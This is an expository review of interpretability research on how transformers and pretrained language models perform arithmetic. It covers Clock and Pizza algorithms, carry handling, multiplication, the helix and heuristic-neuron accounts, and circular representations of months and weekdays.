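Nanda and colleagues tracked the change by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies and without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. The Clock algorithm then developed gradually until about pass 9,400, but performance on new problems did not visibly improve. Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new problems jumped. The Clock algorithm remained because it solves the problems with smaller weights. Networks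 trained without weight decay or a similar constraint never grokked. With enough training data, accuracy on new problems rose without a delay.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes these frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some features start with an advantage because of the random initial weights. It studied two-layer networks without attention.

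### Averaging instead of rotating

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found a second algorithm. In one version, they fixed the attention at equal weight for every position. The heads then couldn't multiply one number's sines and cosines by the other's, and could only pass on an average of the two numbers' vectors.

An ordinary 12-hour clock shows why an average can be enough. Nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five o'clock at 150. The midpoint between them lies in the direction of 210 degrees, half the sum of the angles, and halfway from the centre to the edge. For 1 + 1, both points and their average are at 30 degrees. Both sums come to 2, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, since 30 and 210 degrees are opposite directions. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on this line.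 Each possible answer has a line of its own, and the region closest to it looks like two opposite slices of a pizza. In general,

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

To get the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle, which also makes the two opposite directions equivalent. Absolute values do this roughly, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ordinary neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. The resulting scores are

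Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the weakness of the Pizza algorithm. If two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. On a clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have this midpoint, although the answers are 8 and 10. A network can compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. The fixed-attention network got 32.8% of problems right with one circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with six.

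As a direct test, Zhong and colleagues left one circle in place and compared both formulas with this network's logits. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. They then trained many networks with attention between fixed and fully learned. Those with mostly fixed attention tended towards Pizza and the others towards Clock, though both kinds solved every test problem. Wider networks needed more learned attention before they favoured Clock.

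The two well-understood algorithms describe only a minority of the networks. Circular embeddings appeared in 34% of the successful one-layer transformers and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. The test for circularity was strict, so a few of the embeddings that failed it may be imperfect circles.

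### One template for both algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza networks follow the same abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, the numbers that leave 3 after division by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the numbers that leave 10 after division by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

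A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but the circles can narrow down the answer in a similar way. On the circle with frequency k = 14, the nearest neighbours of 17 are 9 and 25, followed by 1 and 33, so a neuron with this frequency that responds strongly to 17 also responds to those four numbers. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency produces a different group around the answer, which is the number that all the groups share.

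They tested this on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, and on moduli of very different sizes. In the networks without attention, they could replace every neuron with simple waves and keep 100% accuracy. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, which matches their proof that this many are enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. For addition modulo 66, which has smaller factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact groups.

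The common plan covers both algorithms because it doesn't specify how a network combines a and b. A Clock network multiplies, while a Pizza network averages and takes absolute values. Whether they count as one algorithm or two therefore depends on how detailed the description is, and McCracken and colleagues don't contradict the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured.

It is also unclear how far the plan extends beyond modular addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) tried to generalise the Clock algorithm to operations such as combining permutations, but McCracken and colleagues cite later work that found a different mechanism in networks trained under the same conditions. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that for modular multiplication the weights favour either sines or cosines, instead of concentrating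 on a few frequencies as they do for modular addition.

### Ordinary addition and the problem of carries

Ordinary addition involves carries and, unlike modular addition, doesn't wrap around at a fixed number. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers, with each digit as its own token. The model outputs the highest digit first, so it has to account for carries from columns whose digits it hasn't output yet.

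Three facts about a column matter: the last digit of its sum, whether the sum is at least 10, and whether it is exactly 9. A column that sums to 9 passes on any carry it receives. To write the thousands digit, the network uses one head for each of three columns:

- One head supplies the last digit of the sum in the thousands column (ten possibilities).
- Another indicates whether the hundreds column produces a carry, sums to 9 or does neither (three possibilities).
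- The remaining head indicates whether the tens column produces a carry (two possibilities).

This makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez think the MLP has memorised the right digit for each one, but they didn't test this step. On problems without carries, they found that ablating the head for the digit's own column raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

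Their account also predicts that the network will fail when a carry has to pass through more than one column. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the tens and hundreds columns both sum to 9, so the carry from the units has to pass through both to reach the thousands. The heads attend only as far as two columns to the right, so they miss it. The trained network did fail on such sums, although it could handle 45 + 55 = 100.

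Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, fixed this by adding a second layer and building more rare cases into 60% of the training problems. They trained 46 small models, most with two or three layers, to add, subtract or do both, and 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems. The algorithm they derived from the accurate models gives each column one of three values: 1 if it certainly produces a carry, 0 if it certainly doesn't, and U (uncertain) if it sums to 9. The algorithm then works from the left, replacing each U with the value of the column to its right. In 445 + 555, the hundreds and tens are both U and the units are 1, so the thousands receive a carry.

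The researchers used activation patching on four of the models. Changing only the carry that determined a digit changed that digit and no other. In a five-digit model, they kept 48 of the 152 components, each a head or MLP at one token position, and replaced the outputs of the rest with their averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept a random set of the same size. The written algorithm determines all the carries by the equals sign, whereas probes found the final carry only later, around the digits of the answer.

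An automated search found the same steps in all 27 accurate models that could add, though different heads carried them out in different models. Models trained on both addition and subtraction used many of the same heads for both. Subtraction uses a borrow instead of a carry, and when two digits are equal, whether to borrow depends on the digits to their right.

In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found a similar split between layers in other two-layer models, where the first layer mostly adds digits and the second handles carries. He also found suggestive evidence of this split in three language models with 7 billion parameters.

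### Why ordinary training fails on multiplication

For a product of two four-digit numbers, a model has to combine many more pairs of digits. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, used a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer. It reads and writes numbers from the units upwards, so each carry is available in principle by the time the model needs it. One way to calculate 8331 × 5015 is to keep a running sum for each place:

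| Place | Products of digits | Carry in | Running sum | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1×5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Tens | 3×5 + 1×1 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| Thousands | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| Ten thousands | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| Hundred thousands | 8×0 + 3×5 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| Millions | 8×5 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| Ten millions | – | 4 | 4 | 4 |

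The last digit of each running sum goes into the answer, 41,779,965, and the remaining digits carry to the next place. The middle places need the most products, and their carries depend on all the lower places.

When the model trained on problems and answers alone, it got only about 1% of products right, although about 81% of individual digits were correct. It learned the units, tens and ten millions first and the hundreds later, but never properly learned the four places from the thousands to the millions. A 12-layer version had the same problem.

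The same small architecture reached 100% accuracy when Bai and colleagues trained it with implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples included the written steps, which for 12 × 34 would be 48 + 360 = 408. They then removed eight tokens of these steps in each round until only the problem and the answer remained. This shows that two layers are enough to represent a solution, so the first model failed because ordinary training didn't find one.

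The successful model uses earlier token positions as storage. In the first layer, heads attend to pairs of digits, one from each number, and store information about each pair at the current position. When the model writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer retrieve the information about the pairs needed for that digit. For the hundreds digit, they read one pair from the position of the second number's units digit and two more from the position of its hundreds digit. They read the pairs for the incoming carry from the position of the first answer digit.

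A head can only output a weighted sum of two digit vectors, so it first stores a pair of digits rather than their product. Another part of the network has to multiply them, and the attention patterns don't show how. Two other results support the overall account. Changing one input digit changed the successful model's logits for the answer digits that depend on it, while the failed model lacked many of these dependencies for the middle digits. A linear probe also read the running sum much more accurately from the successful model than from the failed one.

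Its digit representations also have a circular structure. In the final layer, a combination of waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 fits them almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). The even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form another, parallel to it. The same waves fit the embeddings less well (R² = 0.84), and this fit is weaker evidence than it sounds because the waves would explain more than half of the variation in ten random values.

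To test their explanation, Bai and colleagues returned to ordinary training without written steps and added an auxiliary loss that trains two second-layer heads to produce outputs from which a linear probe can predict the running sum. Accuracy rose to 99%. This confirms that the running sum was useful and had been missing, but researchers can use this method only if they already know which intermediate result the model needs.

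The failure isn't a general limit on transformers. Bai and colleagues used only 80,800 training problems out of tens of millions, and they cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% accuracy after fine-tuning. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the relevant digits are far apart only because people write numbers in a line. With the digit products laid out in a grid, each step needs only nearby cells, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply. But the grid already pairs up the digits, which Bai and colleagues' model has to do with attention.

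### From small models to pretrained ones

Results from small models suggest specific hypotheses about pretrained ones. GPT-J and Llama also place numbers on circles, so they could rotate those numbers as a Clock network does. If a pretrained model has trouble with carries, researchers can check whether its attention heads use digits from too few columns ahead. Researchers can also apply the same methods to pretrained models, such as comparing the Clock and Pizza formulas with a model's logits.

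Pretrained language models are trained under very different conditions, though. Nanda and colleagues' network was trained on fewer than 4,000 problems, repeated thousands of times, and the models that carried accurately were trained on long carry chains, which are rare in random sums. A pretrained model's training data has sums scattered through ordinary text, often with several digits in one token. Frequencies such as 14 and 35 also come from addition modulo 113, while pretrained models mostly use periods that suit decimal numbers.

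Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use bigger and more numerous circuits, and Quirke and colleagues explicitly don't claim that their algorithm transfers to leading language models. Even in a one-layer network, changing the width or the strength of attention was enough to change which algorithm it learned. Showing that a pretrained model adds by rotation therefore requires experiments on that model beyond finding circles in it.

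## How do pretrained models add two numbers in one pass?

Researchers have studied how pretrained models add by examining them as they directly answer prompts such as "36 + 59 =". The researchers largely agree on where in the network the sum appears but describe the calculation in two ways. One account is that the model combines two number helices into a third. The other is that thousands of neurons each apply a narrow rule, and their combined outputs favor the right answer.

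### Where the sum appears

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) gave GPT-J questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?", with numbers up to 300 and two worked examples in the prompt. They ran the model on pairs of questions that differed only in the numbers and used activation patching to copy the output of a single attention layer or MLP, at a single token position, from one run into the other.

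Copying had a large effect in a few places. One was the first MLP at the number tokens, which processes each number on its own. The others were at the last token of the prompt, in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. This suggests that attention brings the two numbers to the last token, where later MLPs compute the sum.

A large effect doesn't prove that a component calculates, though. Copying a component that only carries the 25 and the 7 would change the answer too. Stolfo and colleagues therefore repeated the test with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. If a component carries the numbers, swapping them should still disturb the calculation. If it carries the result, the swap replaces 32 with 32 and should do little. The table gives the share of the total effect of all MLPs (on a logarithmic scale) that came from those in the second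 half of the network at the last token:

| Model | Different answers | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat (LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic) | 33.5% | 7.4% |

The late MLPs lost most of their share when the answer stayed the same, while the pattern across attention layers hardly changed. So the late MLPs seem to write the result, and attention supplies the numbers. The late MLPs' share was only 8.7% when GPT-J had to repeat a number from the prompt, so they don't just prepare any number for output. Their share was 4.2% when the model had to recall a fact, such as which country Paris is the capital of.

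Baeumel and colleagues found a similar split between attention layers and MLPs in GPT-NeoX-20B. When they applied the logit lens right after each attention layer, the first number to be added was the top prediction at some layer in 49% of prompts, and the second in 45%. Neither number was the top prediction after any MLP. GPT-2 XL, which is bad at addition, showed no such split.

In 64% of prompts, only one of the two numbers reached the top. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model works like a function that takes one number as an explicit argument and gradually transforms the other into the result. But if all three percentages refer to the same prompts, both numbers reached the top in about 15% of them and neither did in about 21%. The model needs both numbers to add, so the lens must be missing much of what attention delivers.

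The same problem occurs with the plus sign, which appeared in the lens as a top prediction only after attention layer 37, although the model had used it much earlier. When Baeumel and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 14 with that from a subtraction prompt, the probability of the correct sum fell by more than 30%.

### How much of the network addition needs

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested how much of the exchange of information between tokens a model can do without. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, and with sums of three numbers, such as 42 + 20 + 15. The full model got 99.4% of these right. They restricted it in three stages:

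1. After layers 0 to 14, they replaced the activation at each token with its average over prompts of the same form that had the same token in that place. The average at "20" still reflects the number 20 and the fact that the prompt is a sum, but it contains nothing about the 42 or the 15.
2. In layers 15 and 16, only the last token could attend to the others.
3. From layer 17 on, the last token had to finish the calculation without them.

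The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the problems the full model solved. The two layers of exchange are also necessary. When the researchers left the model intact but stopped the last token from attending to the others in layer 15, performance dropped sharply on every type of problem they tried. Doing the same in layer 16 hurt performance on all but two types.

Even within these two layers, the researchers removed 59 of the 64 attention heads and accuracy stayed at 95.5%. Of the five remaining heads, 16.21 attends to the first number, 15.13 to the second and 15.3 to the third.

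The restricted model can't compute 42 + 20 at the second number and then add 15 at the end, because the "20" never receives any information about the 42. The full model might work this way, but the logit lens gave nearly the same results for both versions, with the answer emerging around layer 24. Mamidanna and colleagues take this as a sign that the restricted model isn't relying on an unusual shortcut.

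The experiment can't show when the model processes the plus sign. All the prompts in each average contained the same operators, so information about the operation was available from the start.

How well the restricted network works also depends on the task and the model. For sums of two numbers, it solved 85% of the problems that the full Llama 3 8B could solve, and 77% of those that the full Llama 3.1 8B could. For products, the figures were 71% and 50%. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B needed seven or eight layers of exchange instead of two, and even then kept less than two thirds of their correct sums.

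The wording of the problem mattered even more. The restricted Llama 3 8B kept all its correct answers when the prompt was "The sum of A and B is", but only 0.5% when it was a word problem about John's and Jane's cookies and 0.1% when it was a line of Python code. The full model solved nearly all the problems in the last two formats. These formats probably require tokens to exchange information earlier, for example to connect the variable `b` with its value.

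### Combining two helices

These experiments locate the addition but don't explain it. Kantamneni and Tegmark offer an explanation based on their number helix. They studied GPT-J on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which it got 80.5% right, and propose that it adds in four steps:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
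3. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. MLPs 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn this helix into logits for the answer.

The main evidence is that the helix for the sum can replace the activation at the last token. For 36 + 59, this means putting 95 into the helix formula and patching the result into a run on a different sum. At some layers, this raised the logit of the correct answer (95 in this example) more than patching in a reconstruction from 27 PCA directions did, although the helix uses only nine values.

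The behavior of individual components also fits the proposal. Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of the 20 mainly carry the helices for a and b, and most of their effect passes through later MLPs. Five others, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, read the sum's helix and write directly to the logits. The last four do some of both, so they might help compute the sum.

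MLPs matter more than attention heads. Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs produced 95% of the effect of patching them all. From MLP 14 to MLP 18, the outputs came closer and closer to the helix for the sum, and most of these MLPs' effect went through later components. From MLP 19 on, more of the effect went directly to the logits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then looked at what the neurons in these MLPs respond to. They kept the most important 1% of neurons, 4,587 in all, and replaced the rest with their averages. The model still got 80% of its prompts right. They described the input to each remaining neuron as a sum of straight lines and waves:

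input = terms in a + terms in b + terms in (a + b)

Each group of terms contains one straight line and four waves, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. When the researchers replaced the neurons' real inputs with these formulas, the model kept about 75% of its original performance, so the formulas capture most of the inputs but leave a sizeable part unexplained.

The third step has a more serious gap. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J multiplies sines and cosines, as in the Clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the multiplication. Their experiments show that GPT-J starts with helices for a and b and produces a helix for a + b, but it is still a hypothesis that it does this by rotation.

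The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, which got 98% of the sums right. The helix describes its input numbers well, but the helix for the sum had less effect at the last token than in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use other methods too, perhaps because of its gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two signals. It isn't obvious why gating would favor other methods, since the Clock algorithm needs multiplication.

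When GPT-J gave a wrong numerical answer, it was 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, as they should have been if the model were forgetting to carry. The researchers conclude that the problem lies in the last step. The logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so answers that are off by 10 also score highly. The logits also tend to favor smaller numbers, so if the correct answer is 95, the model is more likely to answer 85 than 105.

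### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) sorted neurons by the problems that activate them and reached a different conclusion. They studied all four basic operations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, focusing mainly on Llama 3 8B.

Their map of the network agrees with the others. In Llama 3 8B, addition needs only six attention heads, including heads 16.21 and 15.13, which Mamidanna and colleagues later found for the first and second number. A linear probe could read the answer only at the last token, from layer 16 on. In those layers, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to preserve most of the behaviour. Each operation uses 3,200 neurons in total, and any two operations share only about half of them.

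Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and found that many of the plots showed simple patterns:

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | Results from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | First number is even |
| Digit pattern | A number or the result has certain digits | 1 in the hundreds and 2 in the units |
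| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same | In subtraction, raises the logit of 0 |
| Several results | The result belongs to a small set (division only) | 4, 5 or 7 |

A few of these rules together can solve a problem that none of them can solve alone. For 226 − 68, suppose that one neuron raises the logits of all numbers from 150 to 180, another those of all numbers ending in 8, and a third those of all numbers with a 5 in the tens place. Only 158, the correct answer, gets a boost from all three. In the real model, many neurons each contribute a little. Some respond to only one of the two numbers and don't raise the logits of particular answers, but seem to provide information for later neurons.

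An automatic procedure assigned at least one rule to 91% of the important neurons. A rule counted as a match if it covered at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most, so up to 40% of those problems can fall outside the rule.

The researchers tested the labels by switching neurons off. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. A moderate drop is to be expected if several rules support each answer. In a second test, they switched off the neurons for every rule that applied to a particular problem. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer for the applicable rules brought accuracy close to zero.

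The Pythia result held for every saved version of the model that the researchers examined, from the first that could do arithmetic reasonably well to the last. The rules build up gradually and don't seem to have replaced an earlier method. The neurons still in use at the end of training already account for most of the model's arithmetic in earlier versions.

These ablations are better evidence than the overall figure for the circuit, which is said to reproduce 96% of the model's behaviour. That figure divides the logit of the right answer by the highest logit, so it can be high even when the model would answer incorrectly. For example, if the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has the highest logit, 20, the ratio is 0.95.

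Nikankin and colleagues also asked why the method fails on some problems. When Llama 3 8B got a problem wrong, the matching neurons together promoted the right answer a little less strongly than when it got one right. The researchers had expected to find too few matching rules, but the failed problems had slightly more matching neurons.

### Do waves and rules describe the same neurons?

For a single neuron, the two accounts can amount to the same thing, even though one describes an algorithm and the other denies that there is one. Suppose a neuron's input is the sum of three waves of height 1, with periods 2, 5 and 10, that all peak when a + b ends in 5. The input is 3 for sums ending in 5 and at most 0.5 for all others. If the neuron is active only when its input is above 1, Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it with three waves, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as "result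 ends in 5".

A wave can also look like a range. With period 100 and a peak at 95, a wave stays above 0.8 for sums from 85 to 105, but also from 0 to 5 and from 185 to 198. The descriptions lead to different predictions in those two extra ranges. At 190, for example, a neuron with a true range rule should not respond, while one driven only by this wave should, unless its straight-line term or other waves cancel the repeat.

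The first MLP of Llama 3 8B contains simple cases of both kinds. One neuron responds to numbers ending in 8, which fits a wave with period 10. Another responds to all numbers above 100, which doesn't fit a short wave. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features exist but consider them only part of the mechanism.

On the helix account, the middle layers build one representation of the sum and the later layers read the answer from it, whereas on the heuristics account each rule contributes independently, with no such order. The patching results in GPT-J support a shared representation of the sum. Nikankin and colleagues got similar neuron results in GPT-J, so the rule-like neurons there may well be the parts that build and read this representation. Their most detailed evidence comes from Llama 3 8B, and the sum's helix works least well in its close relative Llama 3.1, so some of the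 disagreement may come from studying different models.

One could test this by replacing only the sum's helix after layer 18 of GPT-J with the helix for a different sum. If the later neurons all switched to the rules that fit the new sum, they would have to be reading from a common source.

Both accounts are also vague about how neurons that receive two separate numbers come to represent a property of their sum. The sum's rough size is easy to represent, because a neuron can add one signal that grows with a to another that grows with b, and become active once the total is high enough.

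That doesn't work for the last digit. To detect sums ending in 5, a neuron would have to be active for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 but not for 6 + 8 and 7 + 9. Both pairs of problems contain the same four digits, so their signals add up to the same total. The signal therefore can't be above a threshold for both problems in the first pair and below it for both in the second. This means an ordinary neuron can't detect the last digit of a sum in one step from separate signals for the two numbers. The model has to multiply signals, as in the Clock algorithm, or first detect particular pairs of digits.

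### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found features for such pairs of digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they replaced the model's MLPs with a substitute made of sparse features and trained to imitate them, similar to the transcoders used on GPT-2. They then traced which features influenced which others on a single prompt, "36 + 59 =", and found two main paths.

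The model adds 36 and 59 using two paths. The first estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The second determines the last digit. One feature is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and it activates features for sums ending in 5. The model combines the two results to answer 95.

Neither path is enough to identify the sum alone, but the two together usually are. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to the estimate of 92. The model doesn't need a separate step for the carry, because the estimate already includes it. However, the estimate has to be within about five of the correct sum. An estimate of 89 would be closer to 85 than to 95.

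The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a lookup table. A table like this can get around the problem with the last digit in two steps. First, one feature detects the pair 6 and 9 and another detects 7 and 8. Then a later feature responds to any pair whose sum ends in 5. The table can be small because there are only 100 combinations of two last digits, or 55 if the order doesn't matter.

Both earlier accounts have counterparts to these two paths. The features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" resemble the range and digit rules, and the helix has separate parts for the approximate size and the last digit. Haiku also has features for the sum itself before it produces the answer, as the helix account requires.

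This doesn't show that Haiku uses a lookup table instead of rotation. The imitation network represents the MLPs with only a few active features at a time, so it might break a smooth, wave-like calculation into separate table entries. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A model's description of its own arithmetic is poor evidence of how it calculates. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1. The traced paths include the step from 6 and 9 to a final 5, but no carry followed by an addition of the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and separately learned to add by being trained to predict the right number. The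 model also writes the explanation in later passes, after it has produced the answer, and nothing in ordinary training requires the explanation to match the calculation.

### From a journal's volume number to its year

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text without a written sum. One example in Anthropic's study is a list of academic references, where the model must predict the publication year after a journal's volume number. Many journals publish one volume a year, so the year is the volume number plus a constant. *Polymer* published volume 1 in 1960, so its constant is 1959. Volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the last two digits of the year come from 59 + 36.

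The prompt gives only the volume number, so the model has to recall roughly when the journal started and add the two. The addition features are active, which suggests that Haiku at least partly calculates the year rather than only recalling a memorised year for each volume.

This is also one of the few traced cases in which a model adds to a year. The model uses the same features as it does for ordinary numbers, though models may not use them for every calculation with years.

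### Symbols, words and code

If the same features work in sums and references, a model may also use the same neurons whenever it adds, however the problem is phrased. Stolfo and colleagues found partial support for this in GPT-J. They ranked the 4,096 entries in the output of the layer 19 MLP by their effect on the answer. The top 400 for problems in digits and the top 400 for problems in words overlapped by 50%, while chance would give about 10%. The overlap with the top 400 for repeating a number was only 22 to 23%.

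In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested the idea more thoroughly in Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama 3.2 models. They posed the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. The format affected the models' accuracy. Llama 3 8B got 75% of multiplication problems right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words.

For each format, the researchers ranked the neurons in layer 16 and later by their effect on the answer. The rankings agreed most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, while lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. When the researchers kept only the shared neurons in these layers and replaced the others with their averages, the model retained most of its behaviour, at least for addition and subtraction. Removing only the shared neurons disrupted that behaviour far more than removing random ones. They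 left the attention heads and all earlier layers intact throughout.

Next, they collected problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one and counted how often this corrected the answer. They also checked whether each shared neuron got the same labels, in the scheme of Nikankin and colleagues, in all three formats:

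| Operation | Failures corrected | Same labels in all formats |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Over 97% | 53.9% |
| Subtraction | Over 97% | 23.5% |
| Multiplication | 80–85% | 20.1% |
| Division | About 90% from words, less consistent from code | 24.8% |

Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost no errors. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same circuit across formats and fails in one format because that circuit is in the wrong state.

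However, the copied activations may already contain the answer. Many late neurons directly raise the logits of particular results, so copying their activations from a successful run comes close to copying the result itself. The high success rate shows that these neurons represent results in the same way in every format, but not why the failed run went wrong. The error could have occurred earlier, for example if attention delivered the wrong number.

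The labels agree less across formats than the corrections might suggest. A neuron can have several labels, and an exact match requires all of them to be the same in all three formats. A more lenient measure is the average overlap between the labels in two formats, where 1 is complete agreement. This was 0.83 for addition and 0.67 to 0.76 for the other operations. These values are well above chance, but many neurons apparently respond somewhat differently when the wording changes.

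These results are consistent with Mamidanna and colleagues' restricted network failing on word problems and code. The late neurons that produce the answer can be largely the same in every format, even though the numbers reach them by different routes. A model would then need format-specific processing in its earlier layers, which Naganna and colleagues left untouched.

Most of this evidence comes from models that represent each number, including the answer, as a single token, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that tokenise each digit separately might work differently, and Kantamneni and Tegmark say these models need an extra step to combine the digits of each number. Such models also have to work out whether to carry a 1 before they can write the 9 in 36 + 59 = 95, so knowing that the sum ends in 5 isn't enough.

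## Do models calculate with the circles found in their activations?

Unlike ordinary addition, adding months wraps around after December, so six months after August is February, not month 14. A model could calculate this by placing the months on a circle and rotating it, as small networks do for modular addition.

### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B for shapes that take more than one direction to represent. They grouped sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions and plotted the activations rebuilt from each group. In GPT-2, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle in one group's plot, the months in another's, and the years of the 20th century in a third's. In Mistral, they found circles for days and months.

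The natural guess is that a model calculates by rotating around these circles. To add six months to August, it would start at 240 degrees on the circle of months and turn 180 degrees, reaching February at 60 degrees.

A model can have a circle in its activations without being able to calculate with it. Engels and colleagues tested models on prompts such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B solved 143 of 144 month problems and 29 of 49 weekday problems, and Mistral solved 125 and 31. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it solved only 10 month problems and 8 weekday problems, about as many as it would by guessing.

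In the two larger models, the researchers then edited the activation at the token for the starting day or month. They moved it to the point on the circle for a different day or month and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching in the whole activation. The circle from the unsupervised search worked nearly as well as one fitted for the purpose. In layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit was 2.01 above the old answer's with the unsupervised circle and 2.58 above with the fitted one.

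The experiment supports the claim that later layers can read the starting day from its position on the circle. Engels and colleagues also see it as evidence that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, but the later layers could use the position only to identify the day and then do the sum in some other way. To show that a model adds days by rotating around the circle, researchers would have to find the circle at the place where the model combines the starting day with the number of days to add.

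### Earlier signs of shared machinery

Gould, Ong and colleagues (*Successor Heads*, 2023) had already found components that models use for both numbers and months. The same successor head can turn 2 into 3 and Monday into Tuesday. Some of the first-layer MLP neurons that matter most for this step respond to every tenth number, which suggests that it depends partly on the last digit.

The heads also favour later items over earlier ones. The features for last digits don't have this bias, so it must come from something else in the heads' input. The heads do more than count up, as the successor head in Pythia-1.4B showed four distinct kinds of behaviour in ordinary text. A head that moves one step can't explain how a model gets from August to February, but the discovery of these heads made a shared mechanism for numbers and months more plausible.

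### Six months after August is 14

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the whole calculation in Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that, to find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 into February. They studied months, weekdays and 24-hour times, along with plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100.

Llama's mistakes suggest that it doesn't calculate by rotating around a circle. If it did, passing December should be no harder than any other step. But Llama answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, and only 55% of them when it was higher. Accuracy also fell on questions that wrap around for weekdays, from 95% to 65%, and for hours, from 100% to 61%. These questions also involve larger numbers, so this evidence is only suggestive.

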